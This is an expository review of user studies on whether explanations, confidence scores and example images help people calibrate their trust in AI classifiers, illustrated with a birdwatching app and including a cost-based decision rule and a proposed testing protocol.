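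In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) combined explanations of single predictions with an overview of a whole dataset. They asked 196 people to imagine choosing a classifier of handwritten digits for a company. All compared two classifiers by their accuracy figures. About half also compared two classifiers using a map of the dataset that marked each image as certain or uncertain, with a few of the digits beside it. "Uncertain" meant that the classifier was either unsure about the image or easy to fool by altering it.

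One of the mapped classifiers had few uncertain images, mostly of badly written digits. The other had many, including clearly written ones. People trusted the first more, as the researchers had hoped. But people were no more satisfied with the maps than with plain accuracy figures, and did not trust them more. The paper describes a difference in mistrust as significant, but the *p*-value was 0.070, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

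Of the 85 people who said what had influenced them most, 36 named the number of certain or uncertain images and 29 named the individual digits. Judging by the number alone is risky, because an overconfident classifier may mark few images as uncertain. Checking whether the uncertain digits look hard to read is a better test, but it requires knowledge of the classes. The experiment compared whole classifiers, so it cannot show whether the maps would help people reject a particular wrong prediction.

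### When people judge accuracy for themselves

Users may also form an impression of a classifier's accuracy by watching it work. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not. Participants then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's answers, although the researchers described the tweets only as "very similar". The analysis covers 286 people.

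The researchers used classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw the words that had most influenced the classifier highlighted, some saw random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlighting. The last column of the table measures overtrust by how often people changed a correct answer to match a wrong label, as a share of their opportunities to do so.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlighting | Reported trust | Changed to a wrong label |
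|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Accuracy affected reported trust more than the explanations did. People rated every version of a more accurate classifier higher than any version of a less accurate one. No explanation made them trust the classifier that was almost always wrong.

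With the most accurate classifier, however, people accepted far more wrong labels when they saw faithful highlighting than when they saw none, even though they reported less trust. Papenmeier and colleagues describe this measure as ambiguous and highly variable. Each person saw only about one wrong label from that classifier, and each group had only about 30 people. If the effect is real, explanations may do the most harm when errors are so rare that users have stopped looking for them.

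People could spot the worst classifier because they could read the tweets themselves. A beginner who can't tell the two hawks apart may use the app for months without learning how often it is wrong.

### Disclosing limitations before use

Developers could instead show users the system's weaknesses in advance. Ventura and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study of AI assessments of skin lesions. They predicted that trust would be best calibrated among people who had seen the system's limitations, and that calibration would improve with experience.

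The 418 participants matched the UK population in sex, age and region, though 66% had a university degree. They watched part of a video about the signs of skin cancer, learned how accurate the system was overall and practised with the display. For each lesion, they saw four things:

- a photograph of the lesion
- a melanoma score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning that cancer was more likely
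- a reliability score from 0 to 100, based on how consistently the network treated the image like its nearest training examples
- a saliency map

The classifier ranked melanomas above harmless moles well, with an AUC of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect ranking). But a classifier can rank well without being calibrated, so a melanoma score of 80 need not mean an 80% chance of cancer.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five introductions. The table also gives each group's average reported trust in the predictions, as estimated by the study's statistical model.

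| Introduction | What it included | Trust, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions | 66.8 |
| Positive examples | Two confident, reliable predictions | 69.8 |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions | 71.3 |
| Full disclosure | One of each | 71.2 |
| Limitations | One of each, plus a demonstration of how small image changes affect the system | 73.1 |

The demonstration showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the system's scores. A check confirmed that this group noticed the difference in what they were told.

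Participants then rated 15 predictions from one of five sets, which differed in how often the system was right. They received £7.20, and the 10% who estimated the system's accuracy best could earn another £1.50. This bonus rewarded careful judgement without favouring high or low trust.

People who had seen the limitations trusted the predictions more than people in the low-information group, and the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as general willingness to trust AI. They also estimated the system's accuracy about six points higher. Perhaps they took the openness as a sign of quality, or the fuller introduction made the scores easier to understand. The differences between groups on a general questionnaire about trust in the system disappeared after the adjustment.

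To assess calibration, the researchers compared the ratings with six measures of the system's performance. The limitations group differed significantly from the low-information group in three of the six comparisons for trust and in four for estimated accuracy.

Ventura and colleagues consider their first prediction partly confirmed. That is generous, because they had predicted that the limitations group would be the best calibrated of the five, and its trust did not differ reliably from that of the three groups that had seen only examples. In the discussion they report no differences from those groups, but in the detailed results, people who had seen limitations estimated the system's accuracy 4.4 points higher than people who had seen only positive examples (*p* = 0.043).

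The results did not support the second prediction. Trust fell very slightly over the 15 cases, but this change was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the introductions. They could not reliably estimate how calibration changed over time. Participants never learned which of the classifier's predictions were correct, so they had little chance to improve.

The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the system's performance, while the introduction added only about 3%. But part of this result follows from how they measured calibration. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70, and the system was right 60% of the time in one set and 75% in another, the ratings would be 10 points from the system's accuracy in the first set and 5 in the second. The set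 would explain all of the variation in calibration, even though nobody noticed any difference between the sets. The trust ratings themselves are better evidence, and the set explained only 6.4% of their variation.

The disclosed limitation also wasn't much help with individual cases. Someone who knows only that blur can change a score can't tell which of 15 lesions the system has misjudged. In Lee and See's terms, such a warning makes trust more specific only if users can recognise the situations it applies to.

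### Teaching users when to rely on a classifier

A more useful lesson for the birdwatcher would link the app's errors to something she can see. Suppose she photographs 60 adult hawks and 40 young ones. The app correctly identifies 57 of the adults and 22 of the young birds, while on her own she would correctly identify 48 of the adults and 26 of the young birds. She would get 79 right if she always followed the app, but 83 if she followed it for adults and trusted herself with young birds.

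*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a method for choosing examples that teach such rules. The method assumes that a person facing a new case remembers similar cases from training and does what worked for those, or falls back on old habits if nothing similar comes to mind. The algorithm repeatedly adds the teaching example, and the region of similar cases around it, that would most reduce the errors the person and the AI make as a team. If every case in a region calls for the same choice, it achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement.

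For each example, the training has four steps:

1. The user solves the case, with the option of leaving it to the AI.
2. The user sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether relying on the AI was the better choice.
3. The user sees two contrasting cases near the edge of the region, one where it is better to rely on the AI and one where it is not.
4. The user writes down a rule for similar cases.

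In simulations with a real image classifier, four teaching examples raised an artificial user's accuracy from 91% to 96%, but this user learned every lesson perfectly. The experiment with people used questions about short texts and a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 people worked through nine teaching examples. Another 50 had no training but, unlike the first group, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

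The two groups did about equally well overall, scoring 58.2 and 57.6 on a scale where 100 means every answer is correct. Trained people did better when they answered for themselves (67.6 compared with 57.6). However, they were more likely than untrained people to leave a question to the AI when it was wrong. Seeing the AI's answers may have helped the untrained group avoid some of these errors.

Half of the trained participants wrote down the right lessons, and they scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. The lessons may not have caused the difference, because more careful people may both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. The fact that half the participants missed the right lessons shows how hard it is to infer a rule from examples, even when the topic fully determines where the AI makes errors.

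In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore had a language model write the rules. They tested the training with a real neural network built to detect traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Every participant received a summary of the network's performance in advance and saw its confidence scores. Each group had about 50 people.

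| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the network, no training | 77.2% |
| With training | 82.6% |
| With training and on-screen advice | 79.9% |
| With on-screen advice only | 81.4% |
| With training based on another method's examples | 80.4% |

The on-screen advice recommended using or ignoring the network's answer for each photograph. Only the group trained without this advice was significantly more accurate than the untrained group (corrected *p* = 0.042). The untrained group had the same scores and summary, so practice with selected examples and written rules seems to have helped beyond what this information alone provided. But training was not clearly better than on-screen advice, since the 1.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

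After training that included the advice, people pressed the button to accept the network's answer in 66.5% of cases, compared with 25.5% after training alone, but they were no more accurate. The published results do not separate correct predictions from wrong ones, so they can't show whether training reduced undertrust, overtrust or both.

The same training had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older language model. They were right 74.4% of the time with training and 75.0% without it. People working without the model were right only 52.8% of the time, so they had less to gain from learning when to ignore it. Mozannar and colleagues also note that GPT-3.5's explanations often included statements of uncertainty, which may already have warned people about many of its errors.

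## Choosing an explanation for the case at hand

An app that computes confidence scores for each photograph can use them to choose which examples to show. If the top score is reliable and far ahead of the others, the app shows examples of only the predicted species. If the top scores are close, it adds the nearest examples of the rival species. Researchers call such displays adaptive explanations.

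### When to show rival species

The classifier gave the hawk on the fence a score of 0.62 for Cooper's hawk and 0.35 for sharp-shinned hawk, so the explanation would show the birdwatcher both species. If the score for Cooper's hawk had been 0.97, the explanation would show her only Cooper's hawks.

A low top score doesn't always mean there is a close rival. Suppose Cooper's hawk scores 0.50 and ten other species score 0.05 each. If the scores are well calibrated, the label is as likely to be wrong as right, but a picture of any one rival would show the correct species only one time in twenty. Asking her for a clearer photograph would probably help more than showing her pictures of ten other birds.

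The bird study gives a rough threshold for switching: at its error rates, showing rivals led to more right decisions only if fewer than about 71% of the names were correct. An adaptive app can apply that threshold to each level of confidence separately. The overconfident app from the discussion of calibration named 60 hawks with 95% confidence (51 correctly), 25 with 80% (16 correctly) and 15 with 60% (8 correctly). It should therefore show rivals at the two lower levels, where only 24 of the 40 names are correct. The table assumes that people make errors at the bird study's rates at every level of confidence.

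| Display | Undertrust rate | Overtrust rate | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 9.0% | 77.7% | 73.8 |
| Rivals every time | 20.2% | 50.7% | 72.2 |
| Rivals for the 40 less certain names | 12.6% | 60.4% | 75.5 |

The adaptive display leads to more right decisions because it makes people more cautious where more of the names are wrong. The gain is small, though. Someone who followed every name would be right 75 times. If the developers assumed the app's stated confidence was accurate, they would show rivals only for the 15 names at 60%, and the number of right decisions would fall to 74.8.

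The assumption behind the table may also be too optimistic. A birdwatcher who learns that rival names appear only when the top name is doubtful may conclude that a name shown alone must be right, and would then be more likely to believe the nine confident errors than before.

Bansal and co-authors tested adaptive explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021). According to Mishra and colleagues, the explanations in that study made people accept more advice, whether it was correct or wrong. An adaptive display that did only this would make people more willing to follow advice without making them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

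### What each error costs

Counting right decisions treats both errors as equally bad. If they aren't, the birdwatcher needs a different rule for when to follow a name. Let *r* be the probability that the name is correct, *a* the loss from following a wrong name and *b* the loss from rejecting a correct one. Appropriate decisions have zero loss.

If she follows the name, her expected cost is (1 − *r*)*a*. If she rejects it, her expected cost is *rb*. Following is cheaper when

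(1 − *r*)*a* < *rb*.

Adding *ra* to both sides gives *a* < *r*(*a* + *b*), so she should follow the name when

*r* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, the threshold is 0.8. At *r* = 0.9, the average loss is 0.4 from following the name and 0.9 from rejecting it. At *r* = 0.7, the average loss is 1.2 from following and 0.7 from rejecting, so she should reject the name even though it is probably correct. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

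The harm from wrongly following or rejecting a prediction can depend on which class the classifier predicts. With a mushroom app, the dangerous errors are following a wrong "edible" and rejecting a correct "poisonous". If poisoning is 99 times as bad as losing a meal, the user should follow "edible" only when its probability exceeds 0.99, but should follow "poisonous" whenever its probability exceeds 0.01.

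The rule assumes that rejecting a wrong name leads to no loss, but the birdwatcher may still go home without the right one. If the loss from that is *e*, the threshold becomes (*a* − *e*)/(*a* − *e* + *b*). With *e* = 1 and *a* and *b* unchanged, it falls from 0.8 to 0.75.

The cost rule also suggests when to show a picture of a rival. At *r* = 0.85, the odds in favour of the name are about 5.7 to 1, and the threshold of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so evidence that divides the odds by about 1.4 is enough to change the best decision. At *r* = 0.97, the odds are about 32 to 1, and the evidence would have to divide them by about eight. A resemblance between two brown hawks is unlikely to be such strong evidence. Rivals are therefore most useful when *r* is near the threshold. A mushroom app and a birdwatching app have different thresholds, so they should show rivals in different cases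 even if their scores are identical.

### When the confidence estimate is poor

Applying the rule requires the true probability, but the birdwatcher has only the app's estimate. Suppose she applies the 0.8 threshold to the overconfident app's 100 names. At a stated 80%, following the app and rejecting its answer appear equally good, and she follows it.

| What she does | Wrong names followed | Correct names rejected | Total cost |
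|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every name | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| Rejects every name | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Follows names with a stated confidence of at least 80% | 18 | 8 | 80 |
| Follows names from levels where over 80% are correct | 9 | 24 | 60 |

With accurate probabilities, the rule reduces her cost to 60. With the app's own scores, her cost is 80, which is more than if she ignored the app.

Calibrated scores can also mislead her, because they leave out what she knows. Suppose the app identifies 100 hawks with 90% confidence and gets 90 right. For 80 of the hawks, it picks the species she already had in mind, and 78 of those identifications are correct. For the other 20, she had thought of a different species, and the app is correct on only 12. The scores are calibrated, yet the app is right only 60% of the time when she disagrees with it. With these costs, she should keep her own view in all 20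 cases.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result in a trivia tournament. Teams drawn from 23 experienced players first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and chose a final answer. When the people and the AI disagreed, picking the answer by the AI's confidence did about as well as chance. On a question asking for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent suggested carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly suggested nitrogen with 87%.

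People's errors were not independent of the AI's either. When one of the two agents agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. The agents were language models answering questions in text, so the percentages may not apply to image classifiers. But any confidence score needs checking on the cases where users disagree with it, because that is where it can change a decision.

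### More acceptance without better discrimination

Explanations might help people where scores fail, by letting them judge each prediction on its merits. Mishra and colleagues tested this with written explanations in the used-car experiment, in which 240 people judged asking prices with an AI's advice. The participants, recruited in Germany and Austria, had bought or evaluated used cars but did not deal in them. A language model, GPT-5.1, gave the advice, and three independent car experts had decided the correct answers.

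The researchers showed half of the participants written explanations of the advice. Separately, they showed half of the participants two verdicts, one based only on the car's photographs and one only on its specifications.

| | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
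| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations led people to follow significantly more of the correct advice. People also rejected slightly less of the wrong advice, but that difference was well within chance, and the researchers found no sign that explanations affected responses to correct and wrong advice differently. *d′*, calculated with the signal-detection formulas, rose only from 0.27 to 0.35.

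Decisions still improved by about three points, because three-quarters of the advice was correct and people followed more of it. If following wrong advice were four times as bad as rejecting correct advice, and so counted as four errors instead of one, the total per 100 decisions would fall only from about 83 to 81. Rejecting all the advice would give a total of 75. The evidence about wrong advice is also weaker than it looks from the number of participants, since only 16 of the 64 listings in the pool came with wrong advice.

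The separate verdicts are a useful test of adaptive displays because they sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted. When they agreed, showing them led people to follow more of the correct advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but reject less of the wrong advice (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When they conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a display could show the verdicts only when they conflict. That would avoid the harm from showing agreement, but the display would also have to explain what a conflict means, because people in this experiment did not treat it as a warning.

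Both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Similarly, one network and one search produced all five pictures in the row of Cooper's hawks, so they aren't five independent reasons to accept the name, though they may look like it.

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which some explanations visibly contradicted the facts. 218 people rated the suitability of six job applicants from 0 to 100. For each applicant, they saw a CV and an algorithm's rating. Three of the algorithm's ratings were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected the rating. For the inaccurate ratings, the researchers made the bars too negative as well. One applicant spoke fluent English and had above-average grades, but the chart showed both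 lowering the rating.

People who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than people who did not, although the researchers had expected them to compare the chart with the CV and notice the error. The charts had little effect when the ratings were accurate. People with charts felt they understood the algorithm better, but were no more surprised by its inaccurate ratings.

The effect of the charts on behaviour came from an exploratory analysis, and the errors all went in one direction. Participants also adjusted a number instead of accepting or rejecting a class, so the results do not give an undertrust or overtrust rate. But the conclusion agrees with a larger set of experiments on choosing staff. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources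 employees, in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice.

### The mushroom studies

Three studies of mushroom picking, unlike these experiments, used pictures as explanations, and their results were better. The studies used a fictitious app called Forestly, built around a real image classifier. Users saw a photograph of a mushroom, decided whether it was edible and said whether they would pick it.

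According to JKU VDS Lab, the plain version of the app ranked the most likely species, showed a percentage and the edibility of each, and combined them into an overall edibility score. The version with explanations added the photograph's nearest neighbours and a saliency map made with Grad-CAM. Any benefit from the explanations was therefore in addition to what users gained from the confidence scores and the names of rival species.

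*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023) tested both versions online with 410 people. People who saw the explanations made more correct decisions and showed more appropriate trust. General information about how the AI worked made no detectable difference, and neither did people's knowledge of mushrooms or AI.

The team then repeated the comparison at an art festival, where visitors walked through an artificial forest and scanned model mushrooms with a tablet. Among the 328 visitors with usable data, those given explanations again made more correct decisions. The festival study did not replicate all of the earlier results on self-reported trust.

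Visitors told the researchers that they had mostly looked at the nearest neighbours and found the saliency maps hard to understand. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in an online experiment with 501 people, and added a third kind of explanation that linked highlighted regions to visual concepts. Nearest neighbours improved decisions the most.

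The benefit varied greatly from one mushroom to another. Explanations worked best if they looked reassuring when the AI was correct, or gave people a reason for doubt when it was wrong, as a saliency map does when it highlights only the forest floor. The researchers could sort explanations this way because they knew the right answers. An app doesn't have those answers, so it cannot reserve reassuring pictures for its correct predictions. It can only choose explanations based on its own confidence, and a confident error will come with reassuring pictures whenever the collection contains a close match.

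The size of the gain also depends on the choice of mushrooms, and the researchers deliberately included only species with lookalikes. The benefit could be smaller for an app that people use on all kinds of mushrooms.

### What the average study shows

The results are so mixed that an average over many experiments is more informative than any one of them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies, from 27 articles, in which people chose between fixed answers. The table gives each effect on accuracy as the difference between group averages divided by the spread among participants.

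| Comparison | Effect on accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only feature-based explanations | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, only example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, only counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

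Most of the benefit comes from the AI's answer, and explanations add very little. In the used-car experiment, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, so an effect of 0.09 is worth about one point. The interval for example-based explanations runs from a loss of about 1.5 points to a gain of 3, which is consistent with both the mushroom results and no benefit.

Haag found that the type of explanation did not account for the differences between studies. This is weak evidence that the choice of examples doesn't matter, because the example-based category combines displays that would have to be separated to test this, such as those showing neighbours from one class and those showing neighbours from several. Haag also left out experiments in which the same people used several displays, as they did in the leaf study.

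Accuracy also combines errors from undertrust and overtrust. If explanations only made people more willing to follow an AI that is right more often than they are, the average effect on accuracy would still be positive, even though people would be no better at telling when the AI is right.

### Can explanations calibrate trust at all?

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* takes the disappointing results as a sign that the whole project is mistaken. It criticizes explanations that developers compute after a complex model has made its prediction, to give users the right amount of trust. The paper defines these explanations as ones that come from a second, simpler model or from estimates of how much each variable mattered.

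If the simpler model matched the original completely, the original would be just as easy to understand and wouldn't need a separate explanation. If it doesn't match completely, the explanation describes something other than the system that made the prediction, and trust based on it may have little to do with whether the prediction is right. The paper also cites a review by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems, most of which offered only shallow support for users trying to make sense of an AI. The paper recommends that qualified experts check a system's predictions against real outcomes, so that people can rely on its record without understanding how it works.

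An unfaithful explanation can still help people catch errors, although the dilemma is a good objection to claims that an explanation reveals how a network thinks. Discrimination can improve as long as the evidence on the screen looks different for correct and wrong predictions. In the think-aloud study, the model's mistakes on both similar cases were a reliable warning, even though they did not show how it had reached its prediction. A faithful explanation can also do harm. In the experiment on offensive tweets, people with the most accurate classifier accepted more wrong labels when they saw faithful highlighting than when they saw none, though that result rests on few cases.

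Retrieved photographs also fall outside the paper's definition. A labelled picture of a sharp-shinned hawk provides information about birds that stays true whatever the network does. The birdwatcher can use it to check the name without considering how the network reached it. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a lack of such evidence may explain their result, since their explanations described how the system had reached its advice but added nothing about the car. In the trivia tournament, Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific clues from the question helped people abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

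The mushroom results fit this narrower view, and they count against the claim that explanations can never improve reliance. But being able to check an explanation doesn't guarantee better reliance. The job applicants' CVs were on the same page as the misleading charts, and people still stayed closer to the wrong ratings. The nearest neighbours in the digit study were real, correctly labelled images, and they also made people more likely to agree with the network.

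If the birdwatcher has only the experts' verification that the app is right 90% of the time, she knows *r* on average but not for the hawk in front of her. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, she would accept every name the app gives, including the wrong ones. She can do better only with information that varies from one photograph to the next, and an experiment would have to test whether a given display provides it.

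### Testing a design on both errors

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an adaptive display is better than a row of Cooper's hawks. The weaknesses of earlier experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy, *p*, and its calibration on new photographs like those that users will take. Decide on the costs *a* and *b* before seeing any results.
2. Prepare at least four displays: the name alone, the name with examples of the predicted class, the name with rivals every time, and the adaptive version. Show the same number of pictures in each display that has examples. If the finished app will show confidence scores, show them in every group.
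3. Draw correct and wrong predictions at random from the classifier's real output, in equal numbers. Use many different photographs, and include both confident errors and unusual members of each class.
4. Assign each participant to one display at random. Follow the procedure of the finished app, so that people get feedback or give a first answer only if its users will.
5. Calculate *u* and *o* for each display, with intervals that allow for differences between photographs as well as between people. Then calculate *d′* and *c*.
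6. Put the rates into the accuracy formula with the realistic *p*, and calculate the average cost per prediction, *pub* + (1 − *p*)*oa*. For an adaptive display, do this separately at each level of confidence and weight the results by how often that level occurs.
7. Compare every display with following all predictions, rejecting all of them, and following only those above the cost threshold.

An experiment needs far fewer participants if half the predictions it shows are wrong. To detect a ten-point difference in overtrust between two displays with 80% power, a researcher needs roughly 390 judgements of wrong predictions per group. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, a participant who sees 30 ordinary photographs will see about three errors, so each group needs about 130 people. If 15 of the 30 predictions are wrong, each group needs about 26. Both numbers should be higher in practice,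 because judgements by the same person or of the same photograph tend to be alike.

The sixth step can change the verdict. Here are the bird study's rates at *p* = 0.9, with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1:

| | Right decisions out of 100 | Cost per 100 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every name | 90.0 | 40.0 |
| Examples of the predicted species | 84.1 | 39.2 |
| One example from each of five species | 76.8 | 38.5 |

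The display with rivals leads to far fewer right decisions than the others. Yet it has the lowest cost, though the differences are so small that a modest error in *u* or *o* would reverse the order. A developer with these results would have good reason to look for a display with a higher *d′* before choosing any of these.

Frequent errors can make people warier, so the best display then needs a second trial, with errors as rare as they will be in the finished app. The trial should last long enough for people to get used to a classifier that is nearly always right. It will include too few errors to measure overtrust precisely, but it can show whether people still look at the pictures after fifty correct names in a row.
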